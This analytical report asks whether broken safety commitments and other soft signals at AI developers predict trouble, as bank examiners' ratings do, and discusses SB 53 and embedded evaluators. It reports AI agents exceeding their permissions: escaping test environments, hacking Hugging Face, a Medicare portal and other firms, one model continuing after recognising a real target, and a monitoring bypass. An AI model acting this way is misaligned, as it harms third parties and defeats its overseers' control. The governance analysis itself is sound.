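A clear breach is the strongest evidence against management, but it is hard to establish because most safety promises are vague enough for the company to interpret them differently. A missed deadline also technically breaks a promise, but the company can repair much of the damage by delivering late.

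The date a company first wrote down its interpretation of a commitment is often the most useful evidence of whether it is acting in good faith. A clarification written a year before the rule matters is probably routine, but one written on the day of a release may be an excuse.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Compute means computing power. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI called its new Superalignment team its main bet but said it expected many teams to contribute.

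OpenAI closed the team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that its budget never came close to 20 percent and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year and then a large final instalment. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

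These figures don't quite prove a breach. If OpenAI had spread the pledge evenly over its four years, it would have owed about 4 percent of its July 2023 compute by the time it closed the team. The New Yorker's figure falls short of that, if it uses the same base. But the four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still keep the promise. The pledge also covers a fixed amount of compute, which becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If OpenAI now has ten times the compute it had in July 2023, the entire pledge equals 2 percent of its current compute.

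In 2024 a group of senators asked OpenAI how it would dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it would not, what percentage it was dedicating (letter on Senator Schatz's office website). BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI said it would continue to uphold its promise of 20 percent for "safety-related research" over multiple years. Altman said the pledge covered "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced by NDTV.

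The original text partly supports Altman, since OpenAI had always expected several teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, whereas "safety efforts" could include ordinary work such as blocking abusive requests to ChatGPT. The broader purpose, which OpenAI adopted after the complaints became public, makes the promise much easier to keep.

Until July 2027, it is probably fairest to say that the promise's meaning is disputed. The dispute still reflects poorly on management, because a company that meant to keep such a promise would have chosen a unit of measurement, set a yearly schedule and put someone in charge of meeting it. An examiner could settle most of the argument by asking for the quarterly budgets in which OpenAI allocates its chips.

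### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised several times to report on the safety of its models. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", as quoted by Transformer. The reports were supposed to cover tests for dangerous capabilities. Google accepted a similar code from the G7 countries that October. In May 2024, it and 15 other companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), which included a commitment to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help to assess the risks of their models.

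On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. Its head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 16 April Google published a six-page model card, a document on how a company built and tested a model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. A longer report appeared in late June.

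None of the promises gave a deadline, so the three-week delay did not break any of them. But people who want to know whether a model is dangerous need the report by the time they can use the model, and Google presumably understood this.

Google's silence about outside testers is closer to a clear breach. The words "if at all" meant that Google could have kept this promise by saying that no government had tested the model. But its spokesperson did not answer when Nolan and Kahn (2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*) asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated it. In late April, Google added a mention of third-party testers to the model card but did not name them.

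That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent safety checks by testers including the UK AI Security Institute, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". But Google told Time magazine that it had given the institute the model only after the March release. Both statements can be true, but anyone who read only the first would probably assume the tests came before the release.

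The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers. The governments that accepted the original promises could have asked for the same terms in 2024.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a difficult reasoning test, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and then said that it had done additional tests. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had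 been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, but this is unconfirmed, though plausible.

### xAI's missing framework

xAI also signed the Seoul commitments, and so agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. That month it published an eight-page draft that covered only unspecified future models "not currently in development". xAI promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May. It missed the deadline without comment, according to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*.

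xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework* on 20 August, 102 days late. On its own, the delay would suggest poor planning. What xAI did in the meantime is more troubling, because it released its Grok 4 model in July without any safety report, as described by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI therefore put its most advanced model on sale while it still had no finished policy for deciding whether such a model was safe to release.

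In its August framework, xAI set an unusually clear limit by committing not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

Of these cases, this is probably the closest to a breach of a promise still in force. An exception for coding models might be defensible if xAI had written it into the framework. But Gallagher argues that dishonesty could matter more in a coding model than in a chatbot, because a coding model can often act on a computer with little supervision. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. Either xAI had started to take the limit seriously, or it had trained the model to pass that particular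 test. An overseer would need results from other honesty tests to tell which.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

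On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a roadmap of safety goals, published Risk Reports with provision for external review, and recommendations for the whole industry.

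Critics who call the change a retreat argue that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and it presumably made the pledge so that people would trust it to resist competitive pressure. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, and Gallagher treats the change as confirmation.

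Anthropic's defenders reply that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy and warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A company that stopped development alone could also leave the most advanced models to less careful competitors.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, offers a less familiar defence. He wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a bad test result would force a ruinous pause, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to find that the model falls just below the threshold. Without the automatic pause, they may be more willing to report a danger.

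Karnofsky's argument is persuasive, but it also casts some doubt on the assessments Anthropic made under the old policy. Although he doesn't believe any of them were unreasonable, an overseer would still want to recheck the borderline cases.

Anthropic announced the change openly, which is good evidence of its candour but no evidence that it controls risk as well as before. Under the old policy, outsiders could apply a fairly simple test of whether the required safeguards were in place and, if not, whether Anthropic had stopped. Now they have to judge whether the reasoning in a Risk Report is sound.

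The charge that Anthropic retreated would be much stronger if a model had been about to reach a level that the company's safeguards weren't ready for. Internal test results and policy drafts from the preceding months would show whether that was the case.

Anthropic also now revises the policy more often. It issued three revisions in the 29 months before version 3.0, and the changelog of version 3.4 lists four more between April and July 2026. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for the smaller revisions, which make weakened wording easy to find. Its list of versions shows none for 3.0, presumably because the company rewrote the whole document.

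### Scoring compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025), is one of the most systematic attempts to score compliance. It scores the public disclosures of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

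A zero on this measure doesn't necessarily mean a company left its weights unprotected. The researchers could score only public information, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences in detail. The study therefore measures openness as well as conduct. The researchers recommend that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they keep each commitment.

The overall score also did little to identify which companies would later have trouble. OpenAI ranked first the year before its agents hacked Hugging Face. The White House commitments are now old and do not cover everything that could go wrong, so a new scorer would have to add later promises, such as the September 2026 pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to host embedded outside evaluators.

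The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked whether the 16 Seoul signatories had kept their commitments. It found that most, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed on at least one component. When most companies fail, a pass or fail result does little to distinguish them. An overseer learns more from which component each company missed and how it responded.

Compliance scores can favor companies that promise little, because they have fewer commitments to break. xAI never signed the White House commitments, so it has no score in the study. The imaginary companies below show how much a score depends on what the scorer counts. The scorer has a list of 20 important safety practices, and each company follows only practices it has promised.

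| Company | Promised at its peak | Promised now | Practices followed | Share of current promises kept | Share of peak promises kept | Share of the list followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 20 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Cautious with promises | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Retreating | 16 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 50% | 40% |

Scoring companies only against their current promises can put an ambitious company last even if it does the most. Scoring every company against the same list corrects for this. Comparing each company with its strongest past promises also prevents it from improving its score by deleting promises it can't keep.

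These corrections have their own problems. Someone has to choose and weight the commitments, since a pledge to stop training a dangerous model matters more than several pledges to publish documents. Holding companies to their strongest past promises could also discourage them from making bold ones or fixing rules that don't work. A scorer could reduce this problem by accepting revisions that offer at least as much protection as the original, though deciding which ones do also takes judgment. A sensible scorer would publish all three percentages so readers can see where they differ.

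### When a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 turned some of these voluntary practices into legal requirements on 1 January 2026. A large developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations) must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks.

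The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, or about whether the company is following its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Gallagher notes that New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contain similar duties to publish a framework and follow it.

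SB 53 did not apply to the events of 2023 to 2025, and how it would treat similar conduct today depends on the type of failure.

| Conduct | Probable treatment under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge | No duty to keep it unless the company puts it in its framework, but a false claim to be keeping it could be unlawful |
| Google's late model card | A violation if the required report came after deployment, although Google might argue that an experimental release was mainly for evaluation |
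| xAI's late framework | A violation, and a release above the limit in its own framework could be another |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause | Lawful, if the company publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days |

The law therefore makes it riskier to break a promise than to weaken it, and companies seem to have noticed. xAI says its revised framework, dated 30 December 2025, complies with the new law. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher says this document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic's more detailed commitments remained in a policy the law doesn't enforce. If so, Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause without changing the document that SB 53 covers.

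The first prominent allegation under the law came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against misalignment, such as deception or sabotage of safety research by the model, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Fortune reported the allegation on 10 February.

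OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reported that OpenAI's safety report on the model said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the original wording was not ambiguous.

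The Midas Project is not neutral, since it campaigns against weak safety policies and, according to The Decoder, OpenAI had subpoenaed the group's communications with journalists during the dispute with Musk. But the allegation relies on OpenAI's own published documents, so the group's motives matter less than they would for a secondhand claim.

OpenAI's explanation has two weaknesses. First, the company wrote the ambiguous sentence itself and published the convenient reading in the report that accompanied the model. Second, according to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If the safeguards depend on a capability that OpenAI can't measure well, the cautious course is to apply them until it can rule that capability out.

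A court might still side with OpenAI. The good-faith exception could protect its statements about compliance, but it doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but it is uncertain whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. California's attorney general is not known to have brought a case over the allegation, but this doesn't clear OpenAI, because an investigation could be private.

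Even a successful case might not deter a large company. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum penalty with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion, which is proportionally like fining someone with $100,000 about 14 cents. However, a court could find more than one violation, and bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine.

SB 53 also leaves much of a framework's substance to the company. Dean Ball, a policy analyst cited by Gallagher, considers this a strength because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to set good standards. But it means the attorney general can enforce a detailed promise more easily than he can object to a thin one. Under the 1996 definition of the management rating, a bank examiner checks whether a bank's internal policies are adequate and whether the bank follows them. FFIEC's 2026 proposal would drop the second check, which is the one California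 relies on most.

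## Whether the AI signals are comparable to an examiner's rating

Some people treat departures, employee reports, board crises and broken commitments as an AI developer's version of a poor management rating. They are relying on an analogy, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Examiners' judgments of a bank's management carry information about later trouble.
2. They do so because weak oversight lets risks grow before the accounts show them.
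3. AI developers also run risks that grow under weak oversight.
4. The four signs at AI developers reveal weak oversight.
5. So the four signs carry similar information about later trouble at AI developers.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion may be too strong. The four signs could be informative and still be wrong far more often than examiners are.

### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

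Research on banks supports the view that examiners' judgments are informative, but less strongly than the analogy requires, because the ratings work best over short periods and few studies test the management rating. Tomy adds that supervisors also act on banks behind the scenes, and that this activity could accompany harsher ratings and itself affect what happens to the bank. A resignation at an AI developer does not trigger supervisory activity of this kind.

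The comparison also depends on why the ratings predict trouble. If a poor management grade predicts trouble because a weak board lets dangers build up, any reliable sign of a weak board should predict it about as well. But an examiner who gives a poor grade has usually read the loan files and audit reports, and may have lowered the grade because of them. To that extent, the grade predicts trouble because the examiner has seen information that a newspaper reader cannot. Studies of banks have not separated these explanations. Ellul and Yerramilli's work on risk officers gives some support to the weak-oversight explanation, because they measured the officers' standing in the company rather than an examiner's opinion.

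The events of 2026 are good evidence that risks at AI developers grow under weak oversight. OpenAI's agents hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. In June one of them broke into an Australian government website, and in July hundreds attacked Hugging Face. International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026) reported that OpenAI has acknowledged it should have responded faster to some early signs. OpenAI also admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). These lapses resemble Silicon Valley Bank's repeated breaches of its own interest-rate limits. But a bank's bad loans build up over years, while a more capable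 model can quickly turn a tolerable weakness in a test environment into a dangerous one, so an overseer of AI developers may get less warning.

The weakest premise is that the four signs reveal weak oversight. All of them can have innocent causes, and weak oversight often produces none of them. For example, four developers let the same contractor run hacking tests on machines that had internet access by mistake. A resignation or a broken promise would probably not have revealed this. A bank examiner might well have found it by asking how the company controls its suppliers, a subject that supervisors included in their draft memorandum for Silicon Valley Bank.

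Judging by the analogy, the four signs probably carry some information about some kinds of weakness, but nobody has measured how often they are wrong.

### How the two kinds of evidence differ

| | Examiner's management rating | The four AI signals |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the inside | A right to see records and question staff | Whatever someone chooses to disclose |
| Regular collection | Every bank, usually every 12 to 18 months | Only when someone speaks out or a reporter asks |
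| Common definitions | One written scale, which examiners apply somewhat differently | None that companies or researchers share |
| Number of organisations | Thousands | Perhaps ten |
| Defined bad outcome | Failure, which has a date and a cost | None agreed |
| Resistance to manipulation | Moderate, because a bank that misleads examiners takes a legal risk | Low, because a company can suppress most of the signs lawfully |

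Outsiders can't easily make up for the lack of access. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued it on 16 November. The state complains that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

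A pilot programme that OpenAI announced in November comes closer to an examiner's access. Four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, will be able to study experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. But Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. The programme also concerns models and their training and monitoring, so it would reveal little about the board.

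The AI signals are collected irregularly, so a lack of reports is hard to interpret. A bank supervisor knows which banks it hasn't examined lately, but a reader of the news can't tell how many departures went unreported. If the press reported 80 percent of departures of safety staff at a famous developer and 20 percent at an obscure one, the famous one would seem to lose four times as many people even if the true numbers were equal. Press attention probably explains part of OpenAI's long list of departures.

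A developer could also reduce all four signs without managing risk any better. It could pay departing employees to stay silent, intimidate its remaining staff, appoint agreeable directors and make fewer promises. Banks manipulate evidence too, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did when they changed the assumptions in their risk models. But an examiner could see both the old and new assumptions and ask about the change.

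The AI signals have some advantages over an examiner's rating. They are public, so anyone can dispute an interpretation when it is made. They can also be more current, because news of a prominent resignation often spreads within hours.

### The security incidents of 2026 as a check

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got into outside organisations' systems without permission. Many of these breaches had the same cause. Irregular, a contractor in Tel Aviv, tests models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test machines should have been offline but could reach the internet, and some of the fictional companies shared a name with a real one.

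Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four test runs in which its Opus 4.7 model took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised that the company was real but continued. The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Gemini guessed a password at one company and used credentials it found online to enter two others. Google says the model stopped each time once it realised the target was real. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Irregular told Reuters Meta's case was the "exact same" issue as Anthropic's. OpenAI also had a case involving Irregular. Hamit's *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026) distinguishes it from the Hugging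 Face attack, in which OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape.

The contractor's error exposed all four companies, including Anthropic and Meta, which are governed differently. A fault at a shared computer supplier could similarly affect both well-run and badly run banks. When every company has the same bad outcome, no warning sign can distinguish between them. An overseer who asked only whether each company had a breach might mistake this for evidence that governance makes no difference.

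The comparison also favours developers that do less testing. Only a company that commissions hacking tests can have an accident in one, so a careless developer that never ran them would have a clean record. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their accidents, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta and Google have since added two more, but four accidents with a common cause are much weaker evidence than four independent ones.

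The breaches do show that a good reputation doesn't guarantee that a company controls its suppliers. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company didn't find it until late July. It concedes that checking internet access before the tests and monitoring them in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The analogy holds better when incidents are ranked by severity than when they are simply counted. OpenAI has the longest public record of soft signals and also had what was probably the gravest disclosed incident, the Hugging Face attack. But if the worst incident were equally likely at each of the four companies, this match would occur by chance one time in four.

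California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI disagree about what the attack shows about the company's management. Bonta called it "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. No court has yet tested the state's allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Irregular cases support OpenAI's reply, but they don't explain the Hugging Face attack, and no other developer is known to have had hundreds of agents take part in a coordinated break-in.

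The companies' reactions differed more than their accidents did.

| Developer | How it learned | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | From Hugging Face, days later | 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| Anthropic | From its own review of 141,006 test runs, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July, six days after finding the breaches |
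| Meta | From Irregular | 5 August, after a press report earlier that day |
| Google | From Irregular, in late July | 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal |

Google said the breaches didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to look for security flaws and pays them for what they find. The comparison is poor because these three companies had not invited anyone to look.

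Google's conduct resembles its handling of the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, so a missed disclosure commitment may predict later reluctance to disclose better than it predicts a security failure. One resemblance noticed after the fact is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test each signal against the kind of problem it most resembles.

Differences in disclosure also make incident counts unreliable, because a ranking by known incidents would penalise the company that searched its records most thoroughly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI told California's investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 cases. The 80 cases were not necessarily successful attacks, and other developers might report similar totals if a state demanded them.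 Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, cites reports that several developers were investigating thousands of possible cases.

### OpenAI's delay over the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved non-public data, but the government says it saw no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released in parliament. (The date of 18 July in KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) is probably a slip for June.)

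OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after the team knew of it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", and that OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

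The 29 days are the better measure of how willing OpenAI was to report, because it could not report a breach it hadn't found. Three days after finding its incidents, Anthropic notified the organisations its models had breached, although it had not yet managed to reach one of them. In 2023 Australia's privacy regulator criticised companies for using continuing investigations as a reason to delay disclosure, according to iTnews' *Australian authorities tire of excuses, delays on data breach disclosure*. The regulator was discussing breaches of personal data, so its expectations apply to OpenAI only by analogy.

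Services Australia has itself been slower to report breaches. Auditors found that it reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. After OpenAI's email arrived, the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Slow reporting is common enough that OpenAI's delay is weak evidence that the company is unusually badly run.

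The way OpenAI reported the breach is better evidence about its management. It sent the email to an inbox for security flaws reported by the public. The email described the flaw in some detail and offered a briefing, so OpenAI was not hiding the basic facts. But it used the procedure for reporting a weakness, even though its own agent had exploited one. Google's bug bounty comparison involves the same mistake. About a week later, OpenAI announced a new framework for tracking and disclosing such cases, which suggests that its earlier procedures were inadequate.

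The delay is therefore a moderate signal about management. It is closer to a supervisory finding than a resignation is, because an overseer can check it against dated records without guessing at anyone's motives. A bank examiner would ask who at OpenAI knew in August, whether anyone told the chief executive or the board, and whether a written rule set a deadline.

California alleges a second slow response by OpenAI, which would make the signal stronger. On 20 September an agent escaped from a training run. According to the state, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. Even so, the Medicare delay came too late to be a warning sign of the Medicare breach itself, and could at most be a warning sign of later trouble at the same company.

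### What chance alone would produce

Suppose an overseer flags three of ten developers because of their soft signals, and four of the ten later have a serious incident, including two of the three flagged. This is weak evidence that the signals predict incidents, because someone who flagged three developers at random would do at least this well one time in three. There are 120 ways to choose three developers from ten. Of these, 36 include exactly two of the four that had incidents, and 4 include three of them, for a total of 40.

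The last column of the table shows the expected results for a useful signal, assuming that 60 percent of flagged developers and 30 percent of the others have an incident. Like the middle column, it covers only cases with exactly four incidents.

| Flagged developers that have an incident | Chance if the signal is useless | Chance if flagged developers have twice the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 2% |
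| One | 50% | 25% |
| Two | 30% | 52% |
| Three | 3% | 20% |

Two successes are only about 1.7 times as likely with the useful signal as with the useless one, so they should barely change the overseer's mind. Three successes are about six times as likely, which is much better evidence, but even a signal that marks a doubling of risk would produce three only one time in five. So an overseer could easily discard a useful signal or keep a useless one.

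Testing several signals makes a misleading success more likely. Suppose the overseer tests departures, employee reports, board crises and broken commitments separately. If all four signals are useless and each flags three developers independently of the others, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one will have two or more successes. These calculations also assume that incidents happen independently, but the Irregular cases were not independent.

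The result also depends on what counts as an incident. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that the security company NewCore found two of xAI's Grok agents had tried 31 times in five days to reach apps on its employees' accounts, without success. Suppose xAI were the third flagged developer in the example. If the overseer ignored failed attempts, chance would produce the result one time in three. If the overseer counted them, all three flagged developers would be among the five with incidents, which chance would produce only one time in 12.

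With 100 independent cases in the same proportions, 30 would have a flag and 40 an incident. If flags and incidents were unrelated, the probability that at least 20 of the 30 flagged cases had an incident would be less than one in 2,000. Bank researchers have far more than 100 cases. Ten AI developers would take ten years to produce 100 yearly observations, and by then the companies and their models would probably have changed too much to compare the early years with the later ones.

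## How an overseer could act on soft signals

A resignation or an employee's complaint rarely justifies a penalty by itself, because many of these signs have innocent explanations. An overseer would have to collect the signs, verify what caused them, grade the company, respond, and later review whether the response was right. Bank supervisors do most of this routinely. Companies and lawmakers have built parts of the first two steps for AI developers, mostly since the middle of 2026, and very little of the rest.

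### Collecting the signs

News reports miss many departures, and the simplest remedy is to require developers to report them. SB 53 doesn't require this when a head of safety leaves, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't explicitly require it. Financial regulation offers two models. A British bank must tell its regulator, normally within seven business days, when its chief risk officer or another approved senior manager stops doing the job. An American listed company must disclose certain executive departures within four business days. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, the company must also describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it.

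A rule for AI developers could combine the two by requiring notice within a few days, with any statement from the person leaving attached. It would have to cover anyone who loses the authority to run dangerous-capability tests or delay a release, even if they stay at the company. Otherwise a company could avoid reporting by keeping its head of safety on the payroll without any power.

An overseer could interview departing employees confidentially, without the company present. Many employers already hold exit interviews, but they ask the questions and keep the notes. The most useful question for the overseer is probably which record to ask for, because an email or a test log can support a finding without revealing who pointed the overseer to it. No known AI law requires such confidential interviews.

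The overseer could compare these accounts with interviews of employees who are staying. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) proposed that a US government agency regularly interview employees of AI companies about the most worrying AI capabilities, how much AI is speeding up research, and the company's safety plans and culture. They also suggested placing government auditors inside companies. The US government is not known to have adopted either idea as a regular programme.

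Regular interviews also protect staff better than interviews held after a complaint. If officials speak to 30 people every quarter, some chosen at random, managers can't easily tell who raised a problem. Interviews can produce evidence that someone can check later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking technical staff whether current methods for keeping models aligned will still be reliable in three, six and twelve months. If most of them expected a method to fail within six months, while the company's published plans assumed it would last a year, an overseer would have a specific contradiction to investigate.

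### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access similar to that of an employee doing comparable work. METR ran the first pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One person spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. METR and the research group Redwood Research conducted a more limited investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. The investigators had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had to delegate much of the reading to unreliable AI agents.

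In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access". Within a week, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the company, control over what they publish, protection from retaliation, candid one-on-one conversations with staff, and direct access to the board.

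Neither company's arrangements clearly meet those conditions. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. An unfavourable report could put Accenture's other income at risk, though the firm may still do careful work. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay for their own work.

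OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. The team had much narrower access to staff than an employee has. If someone outside the list of pre-approved employees contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to others, but an engineer could not warn them quietly, which is the kind of conversation an overseer would most want to protect. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, added that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

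Another of the terms lets Apollo publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This protects OpenAI from rumours but gives the company some control over what becomes public. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, so a series of refusals would be a useful signal.

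Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors investigate. The objection fairly describes how assessors invited by a company differ from bank examiners, who have a legal right to the records. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

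Even with full access, none of these programmes would assess the board or the chief executive. The programmes' technical findings could still help to grade management if someone recorded when the company learned of each weakness, who was responsible for it, and when it was fixed. A vulnerability that an evaluator found in March is much stronger evidence about the executives if it is still unfixed in September.

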